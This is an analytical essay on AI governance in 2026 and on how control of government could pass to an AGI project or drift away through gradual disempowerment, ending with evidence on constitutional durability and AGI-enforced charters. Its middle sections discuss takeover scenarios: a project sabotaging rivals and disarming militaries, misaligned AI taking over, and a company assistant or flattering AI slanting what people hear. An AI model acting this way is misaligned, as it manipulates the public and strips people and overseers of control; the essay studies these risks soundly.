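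The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, have dealt with each other separately. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and President Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten promise between two leaders can matter while both are in office, but their successors might not agree on what it was.

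On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal is the only one of these four initiatives that asks for anything like a comprehensive settlement, and the only one that nobody has yet agreed to.

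| | Who is covered | Does it bind them? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | No, the pledges are voluntary | First steps due on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No | No deadlines |
| US–China talks | The two governments | No published text commits them to guardrails | None announced for the guardrails |
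| UN Secretary-General's call | All countries, if they respond | No, it is a request | A framework by November 2027 |

In each case the people who make the promise can abandon it, and outsiders have little say. Some voluntary arrangements are not public. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2026 under which companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The government chooses the models through a classified process, and in August it sent the detailed framework privately to a few companies, with no plan to publish it.

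Voluntary standards can become law. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and bank supervisors in Basel agreed on how much capital large banks should hold. The committee had no legal authority, but more than a hundred countries eventually adopted its standard in some form. The White House accord could follow a similar route. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give it legal force. The accord could also influence court rulings without new legislation, because judges who decide whether a company was negligent often look at what the rest of its industry does. A company that skipped an audit which five competitors had carried out would have to justify that decision.

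If this happened, the companies would have had a large part in writing their own law. Early choices about what auditors may examine and who pays them would then matter more than they seem to now.

### Ordinary policy or preparation for a founding

Most of the arrangements of 2026, however, may be routine and soon forgotten. Governments have always bought equipment by contract and argued with suppliers about the terms, and companies have often made public promises in the hope of avoiding regulation. In 2023 seven AI companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on safety, and few people would now list these among the basic rules of American government.

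Congress is also preparing to legislate. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed three major proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
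- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes legislation more likely, although President Trump could veto it.

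An act of Congress would replace some of these private rules with public ones, but it might not change the Pentagon's contracts. The main provisions of the three proposals concern which models companies may build and release, while the dispute with Anthropic was about what the government may do with a model it has bought. Congress could pass a strict safety law and still let procurement officers set the limits on military use.

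The same events could be the early stages of a founding. In 1785 commissioners from Virginia and Maryland met at George Washington's house to agree on rules for shipping on the Potomac. Their success led to a meeting on trade at Annapolis the next year. Only five states attended, but their delegates called for the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The shipping agreement would not have looked like a founding at the time. Officials who share incident reports under the Paris Call, or argue about auditors under the White House accord, might similarly learn that they need a broader agreement and get used to making such agreements.

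Most agreements about shipping do not lead to a founding, so a resemblance to 1785 is weak evidence that one is coming. It would be stronger evidence if governments gave negotiators authority to settle permanent rules and decided in advance how countries would ratify the result, or if the agenda covered who commands AI systems as well as how safe they are. Two occasions to check for these signs are the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027, where Andy Burnham wants to agree on his Manchester Compact, and the end of Guterres's year in November 2027. If both pass with only another voluntary declaration, the case for reading 2026 as preparation for a founding will be weaker.

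Seeing what happens when a rule becomes inconvenient helps to tell ordinary policy from incremental drift. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, and the White House and the other five treat this as a breach, the accord has begun to acquire some authority. If nobody objects, it was mostly publicity. The "any lawful use" clause will face a longer test when a new administration takes office in January 2029. Ordinary policies often change with the government, so if a president who disliked the clause dropped it, that would show it had never become entrenched. Keeping it despite that dislike, because suppliers, officials and judges all took it for granted, would be strong evidence of drift.

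The difficulty of reversing a decision is also informative. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September 2026. If its staff replaced Claude by then without much trouble, AI suppliers have less power over governments than Stanger fears. If they needed repeated exemptions, the government was already less free to choose than its lawyers told the courts.

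## How control could pass without a decision to hand it over

People could lose control of their government without anyone making a decision that a later government could reverse. By contrast, when the Pentagon set out to replace Claude, it was reversing its own officials' decision to buy it. Losing control this way might take months, if one AGI project became powerful enough to govern the world in practice, or decades, if companies and governments gradually stopped needing people.

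### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar set out the fast route in their Forethought note of January 2026. Their argument has five premises.

1. The first project to build AGI decides what its systems obey.
2. A large intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.
4. Nobody outside the project checks it before it has that advantage.
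5. The project keeps the power it has gained.

If all five are true, the project ends up as a world government that nobody appointed. The change would be sudden and tacit, with no founding moment.

The first premise depends on the assumption that developers can solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. If they can't, the systems might take over instead, which MacAskill and Hadshar treat as a separate outcome.

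To support the third premise, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project with superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They call this speculative. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

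The likelihood of this depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading project on the same path. If AI abilities double every year on some suitable measure, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. Scale matters because a short burst of progress opens a gap that soon closes. If monthly doubling stopped after three months, the leader would be eight times as capable as when it started, but the rival would catch up six months later.

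Concentration is the extent to which the project can do without outsiders. A project that needs a shipment of new chips every month has to stay on good terms with whoever makes them. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that nobody can yet rule out an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated, though they don't claim to know whether it would be.

### Who could stop it

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get this far, because its home government could monitor it and take control. The US government might not need a new law to intervene. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence. The government might use these powers to stop anyone else from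 training the most capable models.

A government might not need to nationalise an AGI company to control it. The forum post *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* argues that it would take only "a couple of guys with guns" to tell the company that the government wants a part in every important decision. The author finds it hard to believe that national security officials would fail to notice what was coming.

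This is a good reason to doubt that a company will rule the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt the rest of the argument. Officials who joined a company's meetings in this way would be taking control of AGI without a founding, and the government could then become the project that nobody checks. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the EA Forum version of their note, that government leadership might make extreme concentration of power more likely, because governments face fewer checks than companies. A reader there added that democracies have never been tested by so much power coming within elected leaders' reach so quickly.

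Other countries could still demand a copy of the models by threatening war or a halt to chip-making supplies. These threats work only if they understand what is happening while they can still do serious harm. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten than a single country because it would have more force, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

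Rivals might also catch up, or bottlenecks might slow everything down. MacAskill and Hadshar list this possibility first among the things that could happen after AGI, under the heading "Not much". Bottlenecks would affect some of the project's possible sources of power more than others. To automate an economy or equip an army, the project would need factories, metal and electricity, which take time to build or obtain however clever the planner is. Persuasion and sabotage need much less of these, so a project that was years away from having a robot army might still be able to delay its competitors.

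The fourth premise looks the most doubtful, because it requires every government with nuclear weapons or control over the chip supply to act too late or not at all. But if the leader can become 64 times as capable as a rival only six months behind, even a short delay could be enough for the premise to hold.

### When institutions stop needing people

Control could pass gradually without an intelligence explosion or a single project getting far ahead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the case for this risk in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* divides their case into six claims, roughly as follows.

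1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI systems will become able to do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply.
3. Competition will lead companies and governments to use these systems, even if the people in charge would rather not.
4. Institutions that depend less on people will serve them less well.
5. When people lose influence over one of these systems, they also lose some of their means of controlling the others.
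6. People could therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, explained the third claim to 80,000 Hours in January 2026. Once machines are better surgeons than people, he said, letting a person operate will seem as irresponsible as letting a child who is visiting the hospital do it. Armies face the same pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments would have to rely on automated defences because an army without them would lose. AI would gain authority without seizing it, and people could no more switch it off than they can switch off the power grid today.

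States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud says that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. He thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries mainly because free, self-directed people made their countries grow.

Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. Societies whose beliefs stopped people from working or having children used to die out or lose to their neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If machines do the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are very bad for its members and still be as rich and well defended as before. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, including material about whether to hand over more decisions to AI.

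### A state that no longer lives on wages

A government might collect $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and the things people buy with them. If a school programme cost $5 billion a year and raised people's earnings by 10%, it would bring in another $8 billion a year, so a finance minister would have a reason to keep it even without caring about children.

Thirty years later, AI does nearly all the work. The economy has grown and the government collects $300 billion, of which $285 billion comes from the profits of AI companies and $15 billion from taxes on people. The same programme, with the same effect on earnings, now brings in $1.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion less than it costs. The government can afford it more easily, but no longer has a financial reason to pay for it. Strikes have also lost most of their force. A general strike that stopped all wage taxes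 for a week would once have cost the treasury about $1.5 billion and closed the ports and hospitals. Now it would cost about $0.3 billion, and the ports and hospitals would stay open.

In a hypothetical country, the largest AI company pays $95 billion in profit taxes, a third of the total. It threatens to move its data centres abroad unless parliament abolishes the public inquiries that delay new ones, and the finance ministry advises parliament to agree. Most voters hear about the dispute from the company's own assistant, which describes the inquiries accurately but presents them as a quaint and expensive custom. Parliament abolishes them, so residents lose a means of objecting to the next data centre. As the company grows, the treasury depends on it more. Citizens' loss of economic influence has led to a loss of political influence, and the company's cultural influence has contributed.

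*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a country that runs on AI to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens' health care, education and public jobs but don't let them vote the ruler out. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about power than about poverty. People in a country that runs on AI might live very comfortably on payments but have no way to protect them.

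Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. That suggests institutions can survive a large inflow of money that doesn't come from wages. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, staff its army and pay income tax, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

The token-tax paper proposes that governments tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. If the money went into the general budget, the tax would make the state depend even more on AI companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, Tom Davidson suggests a scheme that avoids some of this problem. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time payment, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. Citizens would then have an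 income without having to win the argument over redistribution again every year.

### Owners and their advisers

Davidson doubts that gradual drift would disempower everyone. People will no longer earn wages, but some will still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between countless copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated among people, rather than humanity losing control of it.

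Replying to the post, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the government uses it. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. He also thinks that losing property would matter more than it does now, because people who can't sell their labour would have no way to rebuild their savings.

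These examples show that owners can lose out, but not that they usually do. In both, one group of people loses out to another, so they fit Davidson's prediction at least as well as Kulveit's. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive story about how people would eventually be left without even a small share of the income.

Davidson's other main objection is that people would see the loss of power coming. A few dozen people will control the leading states and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders can have truthful, superintelligent AI advisers that warn them they are about to lose power. Since the leaders deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to cooperate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

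Duvenaud calls good advice the biggest reason for hope, but says it might not be enough. People often see a disaster coming and fail to prevent it, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens use AI to organise against them, just as they already refuse to let AI help people build bombs. Citizens would get restricted versions, while the government kept systems that did whatever it asked. In an exchange about the paper, Duvenaud granted that aligned AI might find ways to stop destructive competition, but he expects this to remain hard because competition happens at so many levels at once.

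Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control states and large companies. He thinks the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it, and he asks whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the state as a whole, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems produce. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders in the first case wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, or why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's question is the better one for anyone designing a government, because a country that automates its civil service has to answer it, even if only by accepting a default.

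Davidson tried to make the strongest case he could that control could pass gradually. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Countries want binding agreements, but each would need its own AI to inspect the other's training data, and neither trusts the other's inspector. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought the scenario was not very likely.

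The disagreement matters a great deal for humanity's survival but less for who governs. Davidson accepts that market competition and cultural change could take power from most people and leave it with a small elite, even if no one in that elite tried to seize it. In a democracy, that would change the basic rules as much as any charter could.

### Votes and revolts

Most citizens would still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that someone must receive the income from automated work, that governments can redistribute it, and that protections against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. In the country that lives on AI profits, a party that promised to restore public inquiries could still win an election.

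In the model that *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adapts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, an elite shares its wealth only as far as it must to prevent a revolution. People have little reason to trust a promise made under that threat, because the threat will pass, unless the elite gives them something lasting, such as the vote. The paper cites a study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, which found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

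This supports the view that laws can protect people after they lose their bargaining power. But in the model, the arrangement lasts only as long as people keep doing political work to maintain it. In the nineteenth century, the threat of revolution faded and came back, so an elite that broke its promises could expect trouble later. If automated police made revolution impossible, the threat would never return. Nobody knows how long the right to vote would remain effective under those conditions. It might remain so for a very long time, since politicians who owe their jobs to elections have their own reasons to defend elections. Duvenaud is less hopeful. He thinks people who live on state payments would have to campaign constantly for a larger share, and governments would look for ways to protect themselves from that pressure.

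People might also resist well before that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes things worse, with hardly anyone fighting back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide decline unlikely. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's Communist Party may control both the technology and what people hear about it.

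Some opposition has already begun, including hunger strikes and attempts to spoil the data that companies use to train AI. Jedlička notes that the workers at risk of losing their jobs are now often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives. Such a break could lead to a negotiated charter, in which case gradual drift would end in a founding moment.

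Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete, but whether resistance succeeds may depend on when it comes. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI use by striking in 2023, when studios still needed them. The Luddites lost because the government sent soldiers against them and the soldiers obeyed. Workers who strike after their employers can manage without them, or who riot against police that cannot disobey, have much less leverage than either group.

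Davidson suggests that people can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual danger gives more warning than a coup. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how people could lose the ability to respond while they wait, even if everyone can see the danger. Each visible crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, so officials hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge it. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as formal procedures for contesting decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. The dates are illustrative, and the model assumes there is a threshold beyond which the loss is irreversible rather than showing that one exists.

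Duvenaud thinks the two routes will most likely combine, with a period of gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade many soldiers, and anyone who hears the coup announced on the radio can telephone a soldier to check. If an automated army is controlled by a few administrators, the general needs only their passwords. Hadshar helped write the argument for the fast route, but in an interview that Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she argued that gradual changes, as well as deliberate power grabs, could give a small elite control of the world's political and economic decisions.

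### Institutions that stay in place

Neither route requires abolishing existing institutions. An AGI project with an overwhelming advantage could leave every parliament and the UN Charter as they were, and might prefer to, since abolishing them would alarm people for no gain. At the end of Sahoo's simulations, people still vote and governments still pass budgets. The small elite Davidson describes might hold its power legally, through ordinary shares and offices.

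The British monarchy shows how far this can go. Monarchs still have the legal power to refuse a bill, but none has done so since 1708. As a commenter on Davidson's post objected, the monarchy's decline was not painless, because one king was executed and another lost his throne before their successors learned to give way. But the later part of the change was quiet, and someone who read only the statutes would still overestimate the monarch's power.

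The absence of a founding after AGI would not show whether the question of who governs was still open. Control could pass without a founding, but most countries also go through most decades without one and without losing control of their governments. Better evidence would come from what happened when a minister or legislature gave an order that the people running the AI systems, or the systems themselves, would not have chosen.

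Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, culture and politics. One simple measure would be how often officials successfully overrule an AI system's recommendation. A fall towards zero could mean that officials had lost the power to overrule the system, or that its advice was nearly always right and they seldom needed to. A ministry could find out which was true by deliberately overruling the system once a year and checking whether its own decision was carried out.

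## Whether a founding would settle anything

A founding could keep control from slipping away unnoticed only if its rules lasted and the people in power obeyed them. Written constitutions have a poor record on both counts. AGI might change this, because founders would no longer have to rely on later generations to uphold their rules.

### How long written constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to list every constitution that independent states had adopted since 1789. They counted 792 by 2006, excluding Britain's. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force.

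Accounts of this research give different lifespans for constitutions, from eight to nineteen years. Some figures come from an early draft that Elkins and colleagues circulated in 2006, and others from their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009).

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 years | The median lifespan in the 2006 draft |
| 9 years | The age that "only half" of constitutions outlive, in the publisher's description of the book, which does not explain the figure |
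| 14.9 years | The mean lifespan in the 2006 draft |
| 17 years | The mean lifespan in the 2007 paper |
| 18 years | The age by which half of constitutions have ended, as the 2007 paper estimates from a survival analysis |
| 19 years | The predicted life expectancy of a national constitution, in the book |

Simple averages of lifespans so far are too low, because they treat a constitution still in force as if it had ended on the day of the count. Suppose three constitutions ended after 4, 8 and 12 years, and two more are still in force at ages 6 and 20. The median of these five figures is 8 years. Survival analysis estimates the share that lasts past each age, leaving out constitutions still in force that haven't reached that age. Four of the five lasted past year 4, or 80%. Three reached year 8 and two lasted past it, so the share falls to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. Two reached year 12 and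 one lasted past it, which halves the share to 27%. The share first falls below half at year 12, so the estimated median is 12 years.

The nine-year figure may be a simple median, like the eight years in the 2006 draft, or a misprint. A University of Illinois page on *The Endurance of National Constitutions* has the same description with "nineteen" instead of "nine". The book's *Conclusion* also gives nineteen years, which is the best single guide to how long a new constitution would last.

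The mean lifespan of a constitution varies widely by region. In the 2007 data it was about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The law lecturer Brian Christopher Jones, in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), used newer data and found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe and North America, where no country has adopted a new constitution this century. His figure includes Britain, whose constitution he dates from 1689, but the mean would still be about 40 without it. A charter that rich democracies wrote for AGI might therefore last much longer than nineteen years.

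These figures show how long a text remained law, which may differ from how long a political order lasted. Elkins and colleagues count 29 constitutions adopted by the Dominican Republic since 1844, but describe its government as consistently authoritarian. Chile still has the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote in 1980, although the country has since become a democracy and amended it heavily. An old constitution may also retain influence after it is replaced. In *Interconstitutionalism*, Mazzone and Tecimer (2023) found that judges routinely consult a country's earlier constitutions when they interpret the current one.

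### What helps a constitution last

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a ruler who wants more power than it allows. A president who wants a term the constitution forbids can give up the idea, get the constitution amended or reinterpreted, or scrap it. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas scrapped Brazil's three-year-old constitution, which barred him from re-election. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia got amendments instead, and their constitutions survived.

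No outside power enforces a constitution, so a ruler's own citizens and officials must enforce it. Each of them might want to resist an unlawful order, but resisting alone is dangerous. A written rule makes resistance easier because everyone can see when the ruler breaks it and can expect others to see it too.

This reasoning led Elkins and colleagues to three features of design.

- **Inclusion** is how widely the public took part in writing and approving the text. Approval by a referendum or an elected assembly went with longer life in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may mean little.
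- **Flexibility** is how easily people can change the text or its interpretation. Their model gives a constitution that is easy to amend a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, and one that is hard to amend a 13% chance. Having a court that can review laws goes with a 43% lower risk of replacement.
- **Specificity** is how much detail the text contains, which they measured by its length. They had expected short constitutions to last longer because they leave more room to adapt, but long ones did slightly better.

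Coups more than doubled the risk of a constitution's replacement, and defeat in war raised it by about half. In their book, Elkins and colleagues compare the effect of good design to that of motorcycle helmets, which reduce deaths by about 39%.

The comparison warrants less confidence because countries don't get their constitutions at random. Political factions that already trust one another may find it easier both to write an inclusive constitution and to keep it. By these criteria, the US Constitution should also have failed long ago. It is short and hard to amend, and a few dozen men wrote it in secret. Lepore writes in *The Philosophy of Amendment* (2024) that it has been effectively impossible to amend since 1971.

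If the finding about flexibility is right, founders face an uncomfortable choice between making a text likely to last and making its terms hard to change, because flexible texts last partly because people can amend them. Suppose a charter requires a human judge to approve every arrest, and twenty years later the legislature amends it so that an AI system can approve arrests instead. The charter may last fifty years, but it will not have settled whether a human must approve arrests.

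Courts can have the same effect without an amendment. *Constitutions and Restaurants* (2010), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, points out that people can't fully rely on even a long-lived constitution if judges might overturn its accepted meaning, whether or not they ever do.

### Whether governments obey the text

A constitution can also stay in force without describing how a country works. Mexico adopted its current one in 1917, but Elkins and colleagues say it did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, or bring real competition between parties until amendments in the 1990s. Its one-term limit for presidents has been much more effective. The nearest exception was Álvaro Obregón, who got the rule amended and won a second term in 1928, but an assassin killed him before it began. A term limit is unusually easy to enforce because everyone can tell when a president has stayed too long.

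In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in national constitutions with measures of how governments had treated people over about three decades. North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, while Australia's lists very few rights, so someone who read only the two texts might think North Koreans were freer. Law and Versteeg call a constitution a sham if it promises a great deal that the government does not respect.

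Their comparison can't show whether writing a right down makes any difference, since a government that breaks its promises might have behaved even worse without them. Adam Chilton and Versteeg took up this question in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), a statistical study of six political rights in countries around the world. Governments tended to show more respect for the rights to form unions and political parties after adopting them. The study found no comparable effect for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech. Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to unions and parties having members, money and a strong interest in defending the rights they depend on.

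If that explanation is correct, AGI could weaken some of the constitutional rights that have worked best. A union can't put much pressure on an employer that no longer needs its members. Parties and churches might keep more of their strength, since they rely on votes and loyalty rather than labour.

### Amendments that came late

Successful changes to a constitution may also follow changes in practice rather than cause them. The law professor David Strauss argued in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001) that amendments have made little difference to American government since the country's early years. In his view, most of them either confirmed a change that had already happened or, like the amendments that promised racial equality after the Civil War, did little until society changed.

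The Seventeenth Amendment, for example, moved the election of senators from state legislatures to voters in 1913. By then, voters in about 29 of the 48 states were choosing senators in practice. Failed amendments support Strauss too. The states never ratified a 1924 amendment that would have let Congress restrict child labour, but the Supreme Court allowed Congress to do so in 1941. The Equal Rights Amendment failed in 1982, after the Court had begun to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently.

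Strauss accepts that an amendment can force the last few states to follow the rest, which matters more than the word "irrelevance" suggests. About fifteen states gave women full voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment took effect in 1920 and forced the others to do the same. An AI treaty that only made the last few countries comply could still be very valuable, because one country that refused a safety rule might endanger all the rest.

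His argument is also about a mature political system. He thinks the earliest amendments did matter, because American institutions were still unsettled. A country that has just replaced its officials, soldiers and most of its workers with machines may resemble the United States of 1791 more than the United States of 1913.

### How AI could enforce a charter

All this evidence comes from constitutions that people had to enforce. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill condenses a longer argument from *AGI and Lock-in* about how AGI could enforce a constitution instead. He supposes that a country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. Preserving it would take four steps.

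1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI the power to do so, by letting it run the country or by designing all military and police machines to obey the constitution, prevent violations and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that the systems now in use still have the goals they started with.

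The first step relies on a mind holding far more information than a document can. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think about cloning. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with a charter's makers and keep a detailed record of their views. Its developers would have to solve the alignment problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an easier version of it would do. They think human-level systems would be enough, and that a dominant power could ban competing systems and so could use slow, expensive methods.

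Enforcement might be cheap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as, by one estimate, a human brain has. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If the price of computation kept falling at its historical rate of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, the annual cost would be between about $300 and $15,000 ten years later. They think a dominant power would need much less surveillance, and would use it mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army.

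Copies protect the charter against random damage. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

The last step deals with a harder problem. An AI system has to keep learning, and its goals may change as it does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often, testing them in simulated crises, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the authorities could start several fresh copies of the original, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them argue. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US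 Constitution.

If the method worked, it would remove most of the dangers that Elkins and colleagues identified. Soldiers who were built to uphold the charter would not join a coup, and citizens would not have to risk their lives to resist a president who broke it. Nobody would need to win over each new generation of officials. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are confident that it could store the information and defend itself against rivals, but less sure that its AI systems would keep their goals. They also claim only that such an institution is feasible, and do not predict that anyone will build one.

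### Who decides what the charter means

Every charter leaves some cases undecided. Suppose one guarantees free elections, and the governing party gives each voter a charming AI companion that never lies but mentions only facts that help the party. An AGI enforcing the charter would have to decide whether the election is free. Its answer would depend on which of the charter's makers its developers consulted, which cases they discussed, and how they trained it when the makers disagreed. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly told King George I in 1717 that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law is the real lawgiver. By that standard, the real lawgivers could be the team that trained the AGI, even though their names do not appear on the charter.

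Madison and Hamilton illustrate the difficulty. In 1791, less than four years after they signed the Constitution, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating another one. Anyone consulting Madison's views to settle the question would have to choose between his 1791 and 1816 positions, and that choice would decide the case.

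Starting several copies of one AGI doesn't solve this, because they have the same training. Their agreement would show that their interpretation was consistent, but not that the charter's makers would have accepted it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several separate sources of interpretation that settle their differences before anyone acts. This would help if rival parties had trained the sources, but the parties would then have to agree on how to break a tie.

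An institution that was very afraid of changing its values could refuse to consider troublesome arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it could even stop progress in philosophy. This would keep its charter stable, but the institution would never find out if the charter was wrong.

### Rivals and amendments

The argument that an institution could last millions of years assumes it has no serious military or economic rival. A single country could build an AGI-enforced constitution but still be conquered by a foreign power, as the Aztec empire was. Stability might even make it weaker. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and it soon rearmed. A country whose machines refused to adopt a forbidden technology could not rearm this way.

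Rivals could instead build a treaty into the AI systems that run both countries' militaries and police. MacAskill thinks this would be possible if each side could verify that the other's systems would obey the treaty. It would also make promises between governments much more credible. Under his proposed convention on the intelligence explosion, the United States might sign a treaty and later become too powerful for anyone to enforce it. If its military systems already obeyed the treaty, the United States would still be bound by it. But the two countries would need reliable ways to inspect each other's AI before either got far ahead, and these may not be ready in time.

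The people in charge may also refuse to give up the right to amend the charter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might want an institution they could not change themselves. They think it might be good to build one that resists all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote. The AGI would then protect the voting procedure but let voters change the laws. If a single ruler kept the right to amend the charter, it would settle only who gives the orders, because the AGI would enforce whatever that ruler wanted next.

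AI enforcement could also remove a practical reason for founders to allow amendments. In the past, rulers who could not adapt a constitution often discarded it, so founders who wanted theirs to last had reason to let later generations amend it. Founders with loyal AI systems could make a constitution impossible to change and still expect it to survive. Whether they allowed amendments would then depend on whether they thought they might be wrong.

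### Permanence without a charter

The same technology could preserve an order that no founding had established. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the government and the army with copies. Such a regime would not need a constitution. Governments that could choose the beliefs of future generations might preserve the customs of their own time, including unwritten ones. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, countries could keep whatever territory they held at the time.

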